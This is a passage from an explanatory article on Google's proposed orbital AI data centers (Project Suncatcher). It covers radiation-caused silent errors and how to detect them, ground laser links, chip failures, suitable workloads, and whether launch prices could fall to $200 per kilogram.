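Such huge errors are at least easy to notice. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits while training two small language models and tracked the loss to the end of the run. The most lasting damage came from errors in the queries and keys, the numbers used to calculate which words are relevant to one another. These errors hardly changed the loss when they occurred, so an operator who watches only the loss would miss some of the worst cases. Errors in most other places caused larger jumps in the loss that later faded. Each injection corrupted 100,000 values at once, far more than a single proton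 normally would, so the experiment is a better guide to where models are vulnerable than to how much harm one particle does.

Silent errors also waste engineers' time. At ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, a team started ten training runs from the same checkpoint. The loss jumped in the first two runs, stayed normal in the next two, and jumped again in later runs at different steps. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the jumps to a defective graphics processor (GPU). Engineers at ByteDance have often spent days or weeks searching for software bugs before suspecting the hardware.

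### Training on 10,000 chips in orbit

At one silent error per 17 rad, a chip has about nine a year. A training job on 10,000 chips would have one every six minutes. With 50 TPUs on each satellite, 10,000 chips would fill two or three of Google's example clusters. A single cluster would have a silent error about every 15 minutes.

The errors wouldn't be evenly spaced, because the satellites would take much of their dose during short passes over the South Atlantic. If 90% of the errors occurred in 10% of the time, the 10,000 chips would together have an error every 40 seconds during those passes. All satellites in a cluster would cross the region together. *AI Infrastructure in Space* suggests adjusting the frequency of checkpoints and other protective measures to the risk along the orbit, which is easy to predict for these passes.

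Training clusters on Earth have far fewer silent errors. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta attributed six interruptions to them during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, and Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ByteDance identified 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours.

Meta's figures come to one incident per 3.5 million chip-hours and ByteDance's to one per 1.9 million. A TPU in orbit would have one silent error per 1,000 chip-hours, 2,000 to 3,500 times the rate in those figures. The real gap is probably smaller, because operators on Earth count only the incidents they notice, and one incident can involve many wrong results.

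The causes also differ. On Earth, silent errors in large training runs usually result from hidden hardware defects, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025). Lei and colleagues traced all 18 of their incidents to 13 faulty GPUs, which ByteDance could remove. In orbit, particles hit healthy chips at random, so removing a chip after an error would not prevent more errors, and software would have to catch each one.

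Random hits are easier to confirm, however, because a healthy chip that repeats the calculation will almost always get it right, and the two results will differ. A defective chip may be harder to identify, since some of the GPUs that Zheng and colleagues examined repeated their error only once in 100 million attempts.

TPUs in orbit would develop ordinary defects too. About 40% of ByteDance's cases emerged around a year after installation. A healthy chip in orbit should have only about nine silent errors a year, so one that has several in a day is probably defective.

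### Catching errors and what it costs

Error-correcting codes protect data in memory but don't check arithmetic, so software has to check the calculations. The GPUs in ByteDance's clusters had such codes, but they did not detect the faults in the GPUs' logic circuits.

A checksum can test a multiplication of matrices, or tables of numbers, without repeating it. For any two matrices A and B that can be multiplied,

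(AB)1 = A(B1)

where 1 is a column of ones. The left side adds up each row of the finished product. The right side reaches the same sums by a much shorter route, without multiplying the two matrices together. If the sides disagree, the chip has made an error. For matrices with 8,000 rows and columns, the check takes less than a thousandth of the work of the multiplication.

Even without an error, the two sides rarely match exactly, because bfloat16 rounds numbers to two or three significant digits. A check strict enough to catch real errors therefore also raises many false alarms. Lei and colleagues use the higher precision at which GPUs add up products internally. Their software then repeats only the suspicious calculations, when the processor would otherwise be idle, and compares the results bit by bit. This slowed training on about 10,000 GPUs by 0.86%. Other methods later found only one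 silent error that the system had missed.

Running every calculation twice would catch nearly all random errors but halve the cluster's output. Xia and colleagues repeat only the calculation of queries and keys, where errors are hardest to see, and check the rest of the model for numbers of abnormal size. They also scale the gradients up before the chips process them, so that a flipped exponent bit is more likely to shrink a number than to enlarge it. These measures added 1.65 to 6.76% to the running time, and two small models trained almost as well as they would have without errors.

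Google already repeats some calculations on the ground to check for errors. When it trained the models described in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its software immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements and compared checksums from each chip to find the source. It repeated 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed real corruption, which works out to about one in every 6,700 training steps.

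In orbit, the share would be much larger. If a step on 10,000 chips took 10 seconds, about one step in 36 would contain a silent error. Repeating those steps would take around 3% of the computing time. Altenbernd and colleagues tested repeating faulty steps on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and found it effective.

The software must catch an error within a step or so. If it saved a checkpoint once an hour and detected nothing in between, each checkpoint would contain the effects of about ten new errors, and the operator would have no clean copy to return to.

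Checkpoints help with errors that the hardware reports. In orbit, uncorrectable memory errors and crashes would together interrupt a 10,000-chip job about every 15 minutes. *Leto* (2026) cites a similar projected rate for 131,072 GPUs on Earth, one failure about every 14 minutes. If each recovery takes 88 seconds, recoveries would take up 10.6% of the running time on Earth and about 10% in orbit. The orbital estimate is somewhat pessimistic, since some memory errors would damage data that the job no longer needs.

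Faster recovery is possible. When Google trained Gemini 2.5, its software dropped the affected group of chips and continued with the rest, which cut the delay from each interruption from ten minutes or more to tens of seconds. A chip crashed by a particle would also need only a restart, whereas a broken chip on Earth has to be replaced.

Detection, repeated steps and recovery would together take roughly 7 to 20% of the computing time on 10,000 chips. This is an extrapolation from clusters on Earth, and nobody has run these defenses at the error rates expected in orbit. Still, it suggests that radiation would make training at this scale more expensive without preventing it.

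Larger jobs would be much harder. On 100,000 chips, a reported failure would occur every 90 seconds, and recovery takes 88 seconds. *SPARe* (2026) simulated training in which restarts take up most of the time. With checkpoints alone, training hardly advanced. It could finish if several groups of chips held copies of the same work, so that others could fill in for a failed group. Even an efficient version of this scheme took two to three times the computation.

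### What the beam test leaves out

The test involved few chips, and the paper doesn't state how many. Only one chip received 15 krad. The rate of uncorrectable memory errors is based on 203 events, and the revised paper gives no count for silent errors. The researchers delivered the radiation within minutes or hours, so the test can't show how a chip responds when the same dose builds up over five years of heat and wear.

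The beam contained only protons. Cosmic rays include heavier nuclei, such as iron, which deposit hundreds of times as much energy along their path as a proton of the same speed. These nuclei are far rarer than protons, but one can flip several bits or cause latchup where a proton would do nothing. Aluminum 10 millimeters thick doesn't stop the fastest ones. A cluster with thousands of TPUs would encounter such particles regularly, and estimating how many chips they would destroy requires a test with heavy ions.

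Converting dose to errors adds further uncertainty because the estimates assume that a rad in orbit causes as many errors as a rad in the beam. Each fast proton deposits less energy than a slow one, so it takes more of them to deliver the same dose. One rad takes about 8 million protons per square centimeter at 67 MeV and roughly 17 million at 200 MeV. Where fast protons dominate, the chips could therefore have more errors per rad than they did at Davis.

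The figure of 150 rad a year is also an average, so it doesn't show the dose during a solar storm. A large eruption can raise the number of energetic protons near the poles many times over for hours or days, and Google's satellites would pass close to both poles on every orbit. All the satellites in a cluster would be exposed at once. The operator could pause training until the storm passed, but the paper doesn't estimate how often such pauses would happen.

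Measurements in orbit will take time to settle these questions. Google's first satellite carries four TPUs, partly to test how they handle radiation, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*. At the rate measured in the beam, the four chips together would have a silent error only about every ten days, even running continuously.

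## Ground links, failures and suitable workloads

All data sent between a Suncatcher cluster and the ground has to pass through the atmosphere, and technicians cannot reach the cluster once it is in orbit. These limits affect some AI tasks far more than others.

### From radio to lasers

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider radio sufficient for a pilot project. Widely used satellite radios send 450 to 1,200 megabits per second, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China Sets New National Record with Breakthrough in Satellite-Ground Communication*. Radio links must share a limited spectrum, and Xinhua's *China's satellite networks gain new high-speed communication solution* (2026) puts their ceiling at about 10 gigabits per second. Lasers don't use the radio spectrum and can carry far more data.

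According to NASA, its TBIRD laser mission, which the paper cites, set its record of 200 gigabits per second on 28 April 2023. *A 200 gigabit laser link beamed from a tissue box sized satellite* (Rojas, 2026) reports that TBIRD sent nearly 5 terabytes in a five-minute test pass. No operator appears to have announced a faster link from orbit since. The closest rate is a Chinese national record of 120 gigabits per second, reported in *China Hits 120 Gbps in Satellite-to-ground Laser Communications* (Aerospace Information Research Institute, 2026). The Chinese link's longest contact lasted 108 seconds and delivered 12.7 terabits.

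Faster tests have been done only on the ground. Japan's national communications laboratory, NICT (2025), sent 2 terabits per second through turbulent city air with terminals small enough for a satellite, but planned only 10 gigabits per second for its first test from orbit. In December 2026, the Chinese institute announced a peak of 1 terabit per second between two points on the ground. According to Jiang (2026), in *China posts highest data rate in ground-based laser communication test*, no mature system yet connects a satellite to the ground at that speed. Equipment closer to everyday use is slower. Janes reports that Terra-M, a new laser ground station, handles up to 10 gigabits per second, and that its successor should exceed 100.

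### Clouds, turbulence and aim

Thick cloud blocks a laser completely, so an operator needs several ground stations. If each station is cloudy a fraction p of the time and their weather is independent, at least one of n stations is clear for a fraction

A = 1 − pⁿ

If each ground station is cloudy 40% of the time, a single station is available 60% of the time, and at least one of five is available 99% of the time. But stations have to be hundreds of kilometers apart for their weather to differ, and a satellite in low orbit may not be in range of five such stations at once.

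Turbulence is a problem even under a clear sky. Pockets of warmer and cooler air bend parts of the beam in different directions, so the light at the receiver flickers. In the Chinese ground test, the link reacquired the signal quickly after a dropout and used a protocol designed for unreliable links. It kept more than 95% of its throughput in strong turbulence. Sending data up is harder than sending it down, because the air disturbs an upward beam at the start of its path and the error grows over the remaining distance.

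The ground station must also track a satellite moving at 7.5 kilometers per second. When the satellite is overhead, its direction from the station changes more than ten times as fast as the direction from one satellite to a neighbor in the cluster. Light takes about 2 milliseconds each way, so the station has to aim 33 meters ahead of the satellite's apparent position.

TBIRD had no moving parts to steer its beam, so the whole satellite turned to aim it at the ground station. A Suncatcher satellite couldn't do this while keeping its solar panels facing the Sun and its other lasers pointed at its neighbors. It would need a separate steerable telescope, or the cluster would need dedicated satellites for ground traffic.

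### Short passes and relays

A satellite at 650 kilometers stays more than 10 degrees above a ground station's horizon for at most nine minutes per pass. Lasers work better above 30 degrees, where the beam crosses no more than twice as much air as it would straight up, but the satellite stays that high for at most four and a half minutes. At TBIRD's speed, a laser could send almost 7 terabytes in that time.

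Most stations can contact a given satellite only a few times a day. *AI Infrastructure in Space* reports four to six contacts of ten minutes each for two research satellites from Beijing. Stations near the poles can make contact much more often, because a satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit passes close to both poles on every lap. Google's first satellite was passing over the Norwegian archipelago of Svalbard when Google received a poem generated by its chips, according to EconoTimes' *Google’s Satellite Returns Its First AI-Generated Haiku From Orbit* (2026). Svalbard is an excellent site for radio links but may be a poor one for laser links because it is often cloudy.

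Relays through other satellites would fill the gaps. Eight clusters spaced evenly around the dawn-dusk orbit would each be about 5,400 kilometers from the next, just within the range of Starlink's lasers. They could pass data around the ring to whichever cluster had a clear ground station below. *Space AI Infrastructure* proposes a separate relay network instead. Satellites in many different orbits would collect users' requests by radio and forward them by laser to a few gateway satellites in each cluster. If a user's relay satellite moved out of view, the network would reroute the answer without restarting the computation.

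### Why some users wait longer

A signal takes 4.3 milliseconds to travel to a satellite directly overhead at 650 kilometers and back. But satellites in a dawn-dusk orbit pass overhead only around sunrise and sunset, except near the poles. At midday in the tropics, the nearest point on the ground beneath the orbit can be 9,000 kilometers away.

Over a full lap of any orbit, a single cluster's average distance from a user is a quarter of the way around the Earth, so choosing a dawn-dusk orbit makes little difference on average. Many clusters spread over different orbits could keep one close to every user, but if they were all in dawn-dusk orbit, they would all be far from a user at midday. A signal's round trip would then take at least 75 milliseconds through laser relays, or about 100 through optical fiber on the ground.

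A delay of 80 to 100 milliseconds is hardly noticeable in a written answer that takes several seconds to generate. It matters more for AI agents, which may consult databases or run programs on the ground many times during one task. A hundred such exchanges in sequence would add 8 to 10 seconds.

### Chips that fail for good

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggest launching spare chips to make up for failures, but don't say how many it would take.

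During 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, Meta recorded about 200 unexpected interruptions caused by faults in the chips or their memory, equivalent to roughly 8% of the chips per year. This probably overstates permanent failures, since restarting a chip clears some faults. If only a third of the interruptions involved a permanent failure, the rate would be 2.7% per year.

With a constant failure rate r, the share of chips still working after t years is

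S = e^(−rt)

The table applies both rates to a satellite that needs 50 working chips for five years. It assumes that spares don't fail while they are switched off.

| | 2.7% fail per year | 8% fail per year |
|---|---|---|
| Original chips still working after five years | 87% | 67% |
| Spares used on average | 7 | 20 |
| Spares for a 95% chance of keeping 50 chips | 11 | 28 |
| Average computing power without spares | 94% | 82% |

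Spares would add little weight. They need shielding, but no extra solar panels or radiators, because they replace chips that have stopped drawing power. The electronics are also light, as in the integrated panels of Gaalema and colleagues. But a full set may not be worthwhile, because the solar panels could lose up to a quarter of their output over the same period, and the satellite might be unable to power 50 chips by the end.

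Wiring in a spare TPU is difficult because a dead chip leaves a gap in the grid that connects the TPUs. A spare elsewhere on the satellite helps only if the connections can route around that gap. Failures in shared parts disable more hardware. If one host server manages eight TPUs, its failure disables all eight, and a broken power converter or cooling loop could disable the whole satellite.

Failure rates in orbit could also differ from Meta's. Launch vibration can crack solder joints, and eclipses repeatedly cool and warm the electronics. Faults that a technician on Earth could fix by reseating a connector are permanent in orbit. Operators can run chips for weeks before launch to weed out those that fail early, but this wouldn't catch defects that take a year to emerge.

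### Aging against newer chips

Even a chip that never fails becomes outdated. Google says that Ironwood, the TPU generation after Trillium, does twice as much work per watt. If efficiency doubled every two years, a five-year-old satellite would do less than a fifth of the work of a new one with the same solar panels. Averaged over those five years, it would do about half as much work per watt as the newest chips.

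Data centers on Earth have old chips too, and Google spreads the cost of a server over six years in its accounts. But new chips on the ground use the same building, power supply and cooling, whereas in orbit the operator also has to replace the panels, radiators and thrusters. The satellite's five-year life limits this waste, because the rest of the hardware wears out at about the same time.

*Space AI Infrastructure* notes that adjustable laser links let an operator add advanced satellites and retire obsolete ones without replacing the whole cluster. The resulting mix of older and newer chips would suit inference, where each satellite can handle its own requests. In synchronized training, the slowest chips would slow down the others unless they received less work.

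### Data moved and computing done

A task suits orbit if it needs a lot of computing for each byte that crosses a slow link. The table gives estimates for an 81-satellite cluster with 50 Trillium chips per satellite.

| Task | Data moved | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model the size of the largest Llama 3 | 60 terabytes of text up, 0.8 terabytes of model down | about 600 billion |
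| Answering text requests, live or in batches | about 4 bytes per token | about 35 billion |
| Low-communication training across several clusters | 0.8 terabytes per cluster every half hour | about 3 billion |
| Recognizing objects in satellite images | 1 to 2 terabytes a day from each imaging satellite | about 1 million |

### Text requests and batch jobs

*Space AI Infrastructure* assumes a model with 70 billion parameters, which needs 140 billion operations per token. A Trillium chip can perform 918 trillion operations per second at its peak. If it averages 40% of that, a satellite with 50 chips produces

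50 × 0.4 × 918 × 10¹² / (140 × 10⁹) ≈ 131,000 tokens per second

A token is about four characters, or four bytes, so the satellite's text amounts to 4.2 megabits per second. The 81 satellites together would produce 340 megabits per second, which one ordinary satellite radio could carry. Reading a prompt takes about as much computing per token as writing an answer, so long prompts would move traffic from the downlink to the uplink without increasing the total.

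The estimate leaves out addressing and encryption, which could multiply the traffic if the cluster sent every token separately. Faster hardware would also increase the traffic. The satellites Google plans to launch in 2029 should each match a data-center rack, according to EconoTimes' *Google Selects Blue Origin for 2029 Orbital AI Satellite Launch* (2026). If each satellite were as fast as today's best rack, 81 of them would produce 2 to 3 gigabits of text per second. Even so, ground-link capacity is a small problem for text. Constant contact is harder to provide, and text services need it because users expect an answer at once.

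*Space AI Infrastructure* simulated such a service with 20 clusters of 16 rack-sized satellites and 640 relay satellites. With 5 million simultaneous users, most received text fast enough for a chat, compared with only about 32% when the relay satellites did the computing instead. The simulation assumed constant sunlight for the clusters and did not test how broken satellites would affect the service.

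Batch jobs, such as summarizing a large archive overnight, don't need constant contact. At 340 megabits per second, the cluster produces about 250 gigabytes per orbit, which it could store and then send down in ten seconds at TBIRD's speed. If clouds covered the station, the results could wait for the next station. *Revolutionizing Wireless Communications with Space Data Centers* also favors jobs with small inputs and heavy computing, and advises against those that often query databases on the ground.

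### Training in one cluster or several

According to the same paper, orbit is a poor place to train large models from scratch, mainly because of the cost of uploading the data. This objection is weaker for text. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or 60 terabytes, which would take 40 minutes to upload at 200 gigabits per second. TBIRD reached that speed only when sending data to Earth, but Google could instead launch the satellites with the data already on board. The objection holds for image and video collections, which are far larger.

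The stronger objections concern the cluster itself. Training the largest Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take the example cluster about ten months. Throughout that time, the satellites would have to exchange data at every training step and detect silent errors caused by radiation, while a chip failed permanently every one to three days.

Low-communication training relaxes the need for constant exchange. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, as a way to tolerate network faults. It works in four steps:

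1. Several groups of chips receive identical copies of the model and different portions of the data.
2. Each group trains its own copy for hundreds of steps without contacting the others.
3. The groups compare their copies with the starting point and average the changes.
4. An additional optimizer applies the average to the shared model, with momentum from earlier rounds, and every group starts again from the result.

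In the original experiments, eight groups that exchanged data every 500 steps matched ordinary training with 500 times less communication. The method also tolerated groups dropping out for a while.

Each group could be one Suncatcher cluster. For a model the size of the largest Llama 3 and batches of 2 million tokens per cluster, 500 training steps would take 27 minutes. Each cluster would then send 810 gigabytes of changes, which takes about a minute over a 100-gigabit-per-second laser link. Exchanging the same amount after every step would require 2 terabits per second between clusters thousands of kilometers apart.

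DiLoCo still needs fast links inside each cluster, because each cluster trains a complete copy of the model. The 2023 experiments also used models with at most 400 million parameters, a thousandth of the size in this example.

Adapting a finished model is easier because the operator uploads the model once and then sends only selected examples or small updates. *Revolutionizing Wireless Communications with Space Data Centers* describes adapting and running uploaded models as the more reasonable uses of orbital computers, since both can tolerate delays. But the files must arrive intact, because even slight damage to a model's parameters can ruin its answers.

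### Data already in space

Imaging satellites collect more data than their radios can send to the ground. *Space AI Infrastructure* gives the example of a satellite that takes 1 to 2 terabytes of pictures a day and transmits at 220 megabits per second. Sending all the pictures would take 10 to 20 hours a day, far longer than the satellite spends within reach of ground stations. A computer in orbit could discard cloudy pictures and report a wildfire or flood immediately.

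Analyzing images from other satellites is the most natural task for a computer in space, but it would use very little of a Suncatcher cluster's computing capacity. A large image-recognition model performs roughly a million operations per byte. At that rate, one Trillium chip could keep up with about 16 such satellites, and the 4,050 chips in the example cluster could keep up with about 65,000. The imaging satellites would also need lasers that can reach the cluster. With such lasers, they could instead send their pictures to the ground, and sending a day's pictures at TBIRD's speed would take under two minutes. Many could also carry a small AI chip. The main advantage of a shared cluster is therefore that it could quickly return results from a model too large to run on the imaging satellite.

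### Scheduling around heat, power and contact

Data-center software generally assumes that any working chip is available at any time. *AI Infrastructure in Space* argues that this assumption fails in orbit, citing measurements from the two Beijing satellites. One carried small commercial computers, including two AI accelerators, at 490 kilometers. A single accelerator could run at full load for about nine hours before the satellite's surface reached its 30°C limit. With both running, the surface reached the limit in 40 minutes, and the satellite had stopped both within two hours.

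Batteries also limit computing. Several days of continuous computing drained them by 35% on average, beyond the 30% they were designed for. Even raising the average drain from 25% to 30% would shorten their life by about a quarter. The researchers therefore want scheduling software to use forecasts of sunlight and contact as well as heat, all of which are largely determined by the orbit.

These satellites are a harsh test because they have little surface for shedding heat. Suncatcher would have purpose-built radiators and would pass through Earth's shadow during only three months of the year. The researchers saw no radiation errors in several months and consider heat and power more urgent problems than radiation. That may not be true for TPUs, which are much larger chips and made frequent errors in Google's beam test.

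Interruptions also affect the software that answers requests. On the same satellites, running a model that interprets images and text heated the computer from 45°C to its 55°C shutdown point in 48 seconds, but some requests needed several minutes. Ordinary software lost its progress at each shutdown and never finished a request. The researchers' program, Rover, completed most requests by saving intermediate results to permanent storage and resuming from them. In tests based on temperatures recorded in orbit, saving the results used 4 to 10% more energy. Suncatcher could use the same technique when it pauses its chips in the Earth's shadow.

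Slow uplinks also make software updates difficult. At 200 kilobits per second, uploading one complete image-analysis program would take 10.7 hours of contact, or about two weeks of passes. The team's update system, SateLight, sends only the parts that changed, so a revision of a tenth of the code takes seconds. If an update fails, the satellite restores the previous version in about 36 seconds, without waiting for the next pass. Updates to large AI models can run to gigabytes even when only the changes are sent, so a Suncatcher cluster would need a much faster uplink.

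## How far launch prices would have to fall

Google's researchers think the price of launching to low Earth orbit could fall to $200 per kilogram or less by the mid-2030s. They put the current price at $3,600 per kilogram, so launching the 575-kilogram example satellite would cost about $2.1 million now and $115,000 at $200 per kilogram.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that SpaceX and others often cite $200 per kilogram as the price at which launch may stop being the main limit on ambitious projects. They estimate that at that price, launching a kilowatt of satellite power would cost roughly as much per year as a kilowatt of electricity for a data center on Earth. Turyshev sets a stricter condition that includes the cost of building the satellite. If a satellite weighs 40 kilograms for each kilowatt of computing, launch and construction together can cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per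 kilogram for orbit to compete with the ground. Launch at $200 per kilogram would use up between a fifth and four-fifths of that.

### What launches cost today

SpaceX lists a Falcon 9 launch at $74 million, according to Live in the Future. The rocket lifts about 17.5 tonnes if SpaceX recovers the booster (the large first stage) and up to 22.8 tonnes if it doesn't, so the list price works out to $3,200 to $4,200 per kilogram. Falcon Heavy, which straps three Falcon 9 boosters together, has a list price of over $150 million, according to the investor newsletter longyield.

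In the table, the prices for Blue Origin's New Glenn and Rocket Lab's small Electron are commonly reported estimates.

| Rocket | Price per launch | Payload to low orbit | Price per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron | about $8 million | 0.3 tonnes | about $27,000 |
| Falcon 9, booster recovered | $74 million | 17.5 tonnes | $4,200 |
| New Glenn | about $110 million | 45 tonnes | about $2,400 |
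| Falcon Heavy, no boosters recovered | over $150 million | 63.8 tonnes | over $2,350 |
| Starship at Google's threshold | $20 million | 100 tonnes | $200 |

These figures assume a full rocket, but many customers pay for capacity they don't use. Google's orbit is also harder to reach than most. A rocket flying east from Texas gains about 0.4 kilometers per second from the Earth's rotation. A dawn-dusk orbit runs slightly against that rotation, so the same rocket can carry less to it. The paper doesn't account for this. If SpaceX charged $200 per kilogram for the easiest orbits, Google would pay more than that to reach its own.

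### The learning curve

In many industries, prices fall by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative output doubles. Jessica Bloom, who did the paper's launch analysis, applied this pattern to the total mass SpaceX has launched:

P = P₀ (M/M₀)^log₂(1 − r)

P₀ is the price when the total mass was M₀, P is the price once the total reaches M, and r is the learning rate, the fall in price per doubling. Solved for the mass, the formula becomes

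M = M₀ (P₀/P)^(−1/log₂(1 − r))

Bloom started from the introduction of Falcon Heavy in 2018, when the price was about $1,800 per kilogram and SpaceX had launched about 400 tonnes. The price has to fall to a ninth of that. With a learning rate of 20%, the exponent is 3.11:

M = 400 t × 9^3.11 ≈ 370,000 t

This takes almost ten doublings. If each Starship carried 200 tonnes, SpaceX would need about 1,800 flights, or 180 a year for ten years. That rate is comparable to the 165 Falcon rockets the company launched in 2025. Launching enough mass would be harder, because those rockets carried only about 2,200 tonnes in total, and the calculation requires an average of 37,000 tonnes a year.

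### How much the answer can move

The 20% rate is based on SpaceX's launches from 2008 to 2018. Its first successful rocket, Falcon 1, cost at least $30,000 per kilogram and carried a dummy payload of 165 kilograms in 2008. By 2018, SpaceX's total launched mass had doubled about 11 times and the price per kilogram had fallen 17-fold, or 22% per doubling. But the first six doublings brought the total to only about 10 tonnes, less than one Falcon 9 can carry. The price also fell mostly in two jumps, when Falcon 9 and then Falcon Heavy appeared, so the curve reflects the differences among three rockets more than steady improvement.

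Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found rates of about 18 to 24%, depending on the price data and the rocket they started from. Over ten doublings, this small difference in rates compounds into a much larger difference in price.

| Learning rate | Starting mass | Target price | Mass still to launch | Flights of 200 tonnes | Flights of 100 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 400 t | $200/kg | 100,000 t | 510 | 1,000 |
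| 20% | 400 t | $300/kg | 104,000 t | 520 | 1,040 |
| 20% | 400 t | $200/kg | 370,000 t | 1,800 | 3,700 |
| 18% | 400 t | $200/kg | 860,000 t | 4,300 | 8,600 |
| 20% | 5,000 t | $200/kg | 4.6 million t | 23,000 | 46,000 |

The second row favors Google. If 72% less mass were launched than the main case requires, the price would still fall to $300, so a large shortfall in launches would leave the price fairly close to the target.

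The last row uses 5,000 tonnes, a cautious estimate of everything SpaceX has launched so far, and keeps the starting price at $1,800. The required mass rises in proportion to the starting mass, to a level that no launch plan for the 2030s could meet. The researchers acknowledge in the revised paper that the result is highly sensitive to this choice. They defend 2018 by arguing that a new rocket's price at its introduction probably reflects what it really costs to fly.

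Prices since then fit the later starting point better. On Google's curve, the price should have dropped to about $800 per kilogram by the time SpaceX had launched 5,000 tonnes. Instead, the list price of a Falcon 9 rose from about $62 million in 2018 to $74 million, though it fell by perhaps 10% after inflation. Falcon Heavy now costs more per kilogram than Bloom's starting price of $1,800.

The researchers cite solar panels as a precedent, since their price has fallen about 20% with each doubling of cumulative production for more than 40 years. But many manufacturers compete to sell panels, while SpaceX alone launches over 80% of the mass that reaches orbit. The researchers say they are estimating what price the underlying economics could support, not predicting the actual price. An estimate of Starship's cost is better evidence for that than the history of solar panel prices.

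### What a Starship flight might cost

Starship consists of a booster, called Super Heavy, and an upper stage, usually called the ship. SpaceX wants to recover and refly both, whereas every Falcon 9 flight uses up an upper stage. Bloom took the payload, dimensions and engine count from SpaceX's plans for a fourth version of Starship, and estimated repair costs and failure rates from Falcon 9. Her results roughly follow a simple rule:

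cost per kilogram ≈ $450/N + refurbishment + $8

N is the number of times each part flies. The $450 is the cost of building the rocket per kilogram of payload at full load, and the $8 is the cost of propellant per kilogram. For a payload of 200 tonnes, the rocket would cost about $90 million to build and $1.6 million to fill with propellant.

Without reuse, launching a kilogram costs about $460. Ten uses reduce this to $60 at most, and 100 uses to about $15. Most of the savings come from the first ten uses, so Google's target doesn't depend on SpaceX reaching its goal of 100. At 100 uses, the cost of refurbishment matters more. Bloom assumed that it is about 1% of the vehicle's price, as with Falcon 9. At 15%, launching a kilogram would cost $38 instead of $15. Reuse doesn't reduce the cost of propellant, so the launch cost can't fall below that.

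The payload is the most doubtful input. The Space Review reports that the current version, Starship V3, should carry up to 100 tonnes. If a flight costs the same but carries half the assumed payload, every figure doubles, to about $920 per kilogram without reuse and $120 with ten uses. In *Starship’s path to reusability looks murky after SpaceX’s S-1* (2026), the satellite analyst Tim Farrar independently estimates that a launch without full reuse may cost as much as $100 million, or $1,000 per kilogram.

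The paper's listed inputs also leave out launch sites, staff and the cost of developing the rocket. SpaceX had spent over $15 billion on Starship by the spring of 2026, according to Roulette and Wang of Reuters. Spread over 370,000 tonnes, that adds $41 per kilogram, more than the entire cost in the 100-use case.

### From cost to price

SpaceX charges what customers will pay. By longyield's estimate, a Falcon 9 flight with a well-used booster costs the company less than $28 million, and it charges $74 million. Reuse has made the rocket much cheaper to fly since 2018, but SpaceX has kept most of the savings.

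If m is the share of the price that SpaceX keeps as margin, then

price = cost / (1 − m)

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues assume a 75% margin, the highest estimate they found for SpaceX. At that margin, a cost of $60 gives a price of $240, which is why they say customers would pay less than $250 with only ten uses. That is close to the $200 threshold but still above it. To charge $200 at the same margin, SpaceX would have to cut its cost to $50.

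If SpaceX flew each part ten times with a 100-tonne payload, a 75% margin would give a price of about $480 per kilogram. Selling at $200 would cut the margin to 40%. To keep the margin at 75% at that price, SpaceX would have to fly each part about 30 times. One Falcon 9 booster has already flown 34 times, so this is realistic for a first stage. An upper stage is harder to reuse because it returns from orbital speed and has to survive far more heat.

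The researchers expect competition, from Blue Origin in particular, to reduce SpaceX's margins.

### Starship and New Glenn so far

SpaceX deliberately kept Starship's first 13 flights short of orbit. On the thirteenth, in July 2026, the booster came down on target off Texas but hit the water hard, according to Spaceflight Now's *Super Heavy-Starship rocket chalks up mostly successful test flight* (2026). Foust's *Starship (finally) reaches orbit* (2026) reports that flight 14 reached orbit on 28 September and released 26 Starlink V3 satellites. One of the ship's six engines shut down during the climb, and SpaceX ended the mission early as a precaution.

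Flight 15, on 13 November, released another 26 satellites. After more than 22 hours, the ship returned to Texas, where the launch tower's mechanical arms caught it for the first time, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test* (2026). Cosmic Log's *Starship soars, but SpaceX misses out on booster catch* (2026) reports that SpaceX had also planned to catch the booster but diverted it to the sea over safety concerns. SpaceX has therefore never recovered both stages from one flight at the launch site.

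Starship's Flight 16 could launch on 16 December at the earliest, 33 days after Flight 15, which would be the shortest gap yet (Lausson, 2026, *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship en 33 jours*). At that pace, SpaceX would fly Starship about 11 times a year. Google's main case needs a flight every two days, or about 180 a year.

Each orbital flight of Starship has also been less than half full so far. The payload bay can hold up to 60 of the satellites, according to Roulette and Wang. SpaceX reflew two older boosters once each in 2025, but no ship has flown twice. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, expects to refly both stages by early 2027 and to achieve full reuse with quick turnarounds later that year. His dates tend to slip, though not always by much. In early August, he said SpaceX would try to catch the ship at the end of that month, and it caught the ship in mid-November.

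New Glenn made its first flight in January 2025. On its second flight, that November, Blue Origin became the second company to recover the booster of an orbital rocket (Wicho, *Blue Origin consigue recuperar la primera etapa de su cohete New Glenn*, 2025). On 28 May 2026, a New Glenn exploded during an engine test on the ground. The explosion destroyed the rocket and damaged New Glenn's only working launch pad (Tech Times, *Blue Origin Targets New Glenn Return in 2026*, 2026). Blue Origin had hoped to fly again by the end of the year, but EconoTimes' *Blue Origin Targets January 2027 for Next New Glenn Flight, Reuters Reports* (2026) gives January 2027 as the new target.

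Blue Origin plans additional launch pads in Florida, a larger version of New Glenn and a much higher flight rate, according to Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin to add new Florida launch pads* (2026). Google has booked New Glenn for its 2029 satellites. But the present rocket can't come close to $200 per kilogram. At that price, a full 45-tonne load would sell for only $9 million, and Blue Origin throws away an upper stage on every flight.

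### Sooner, later or never

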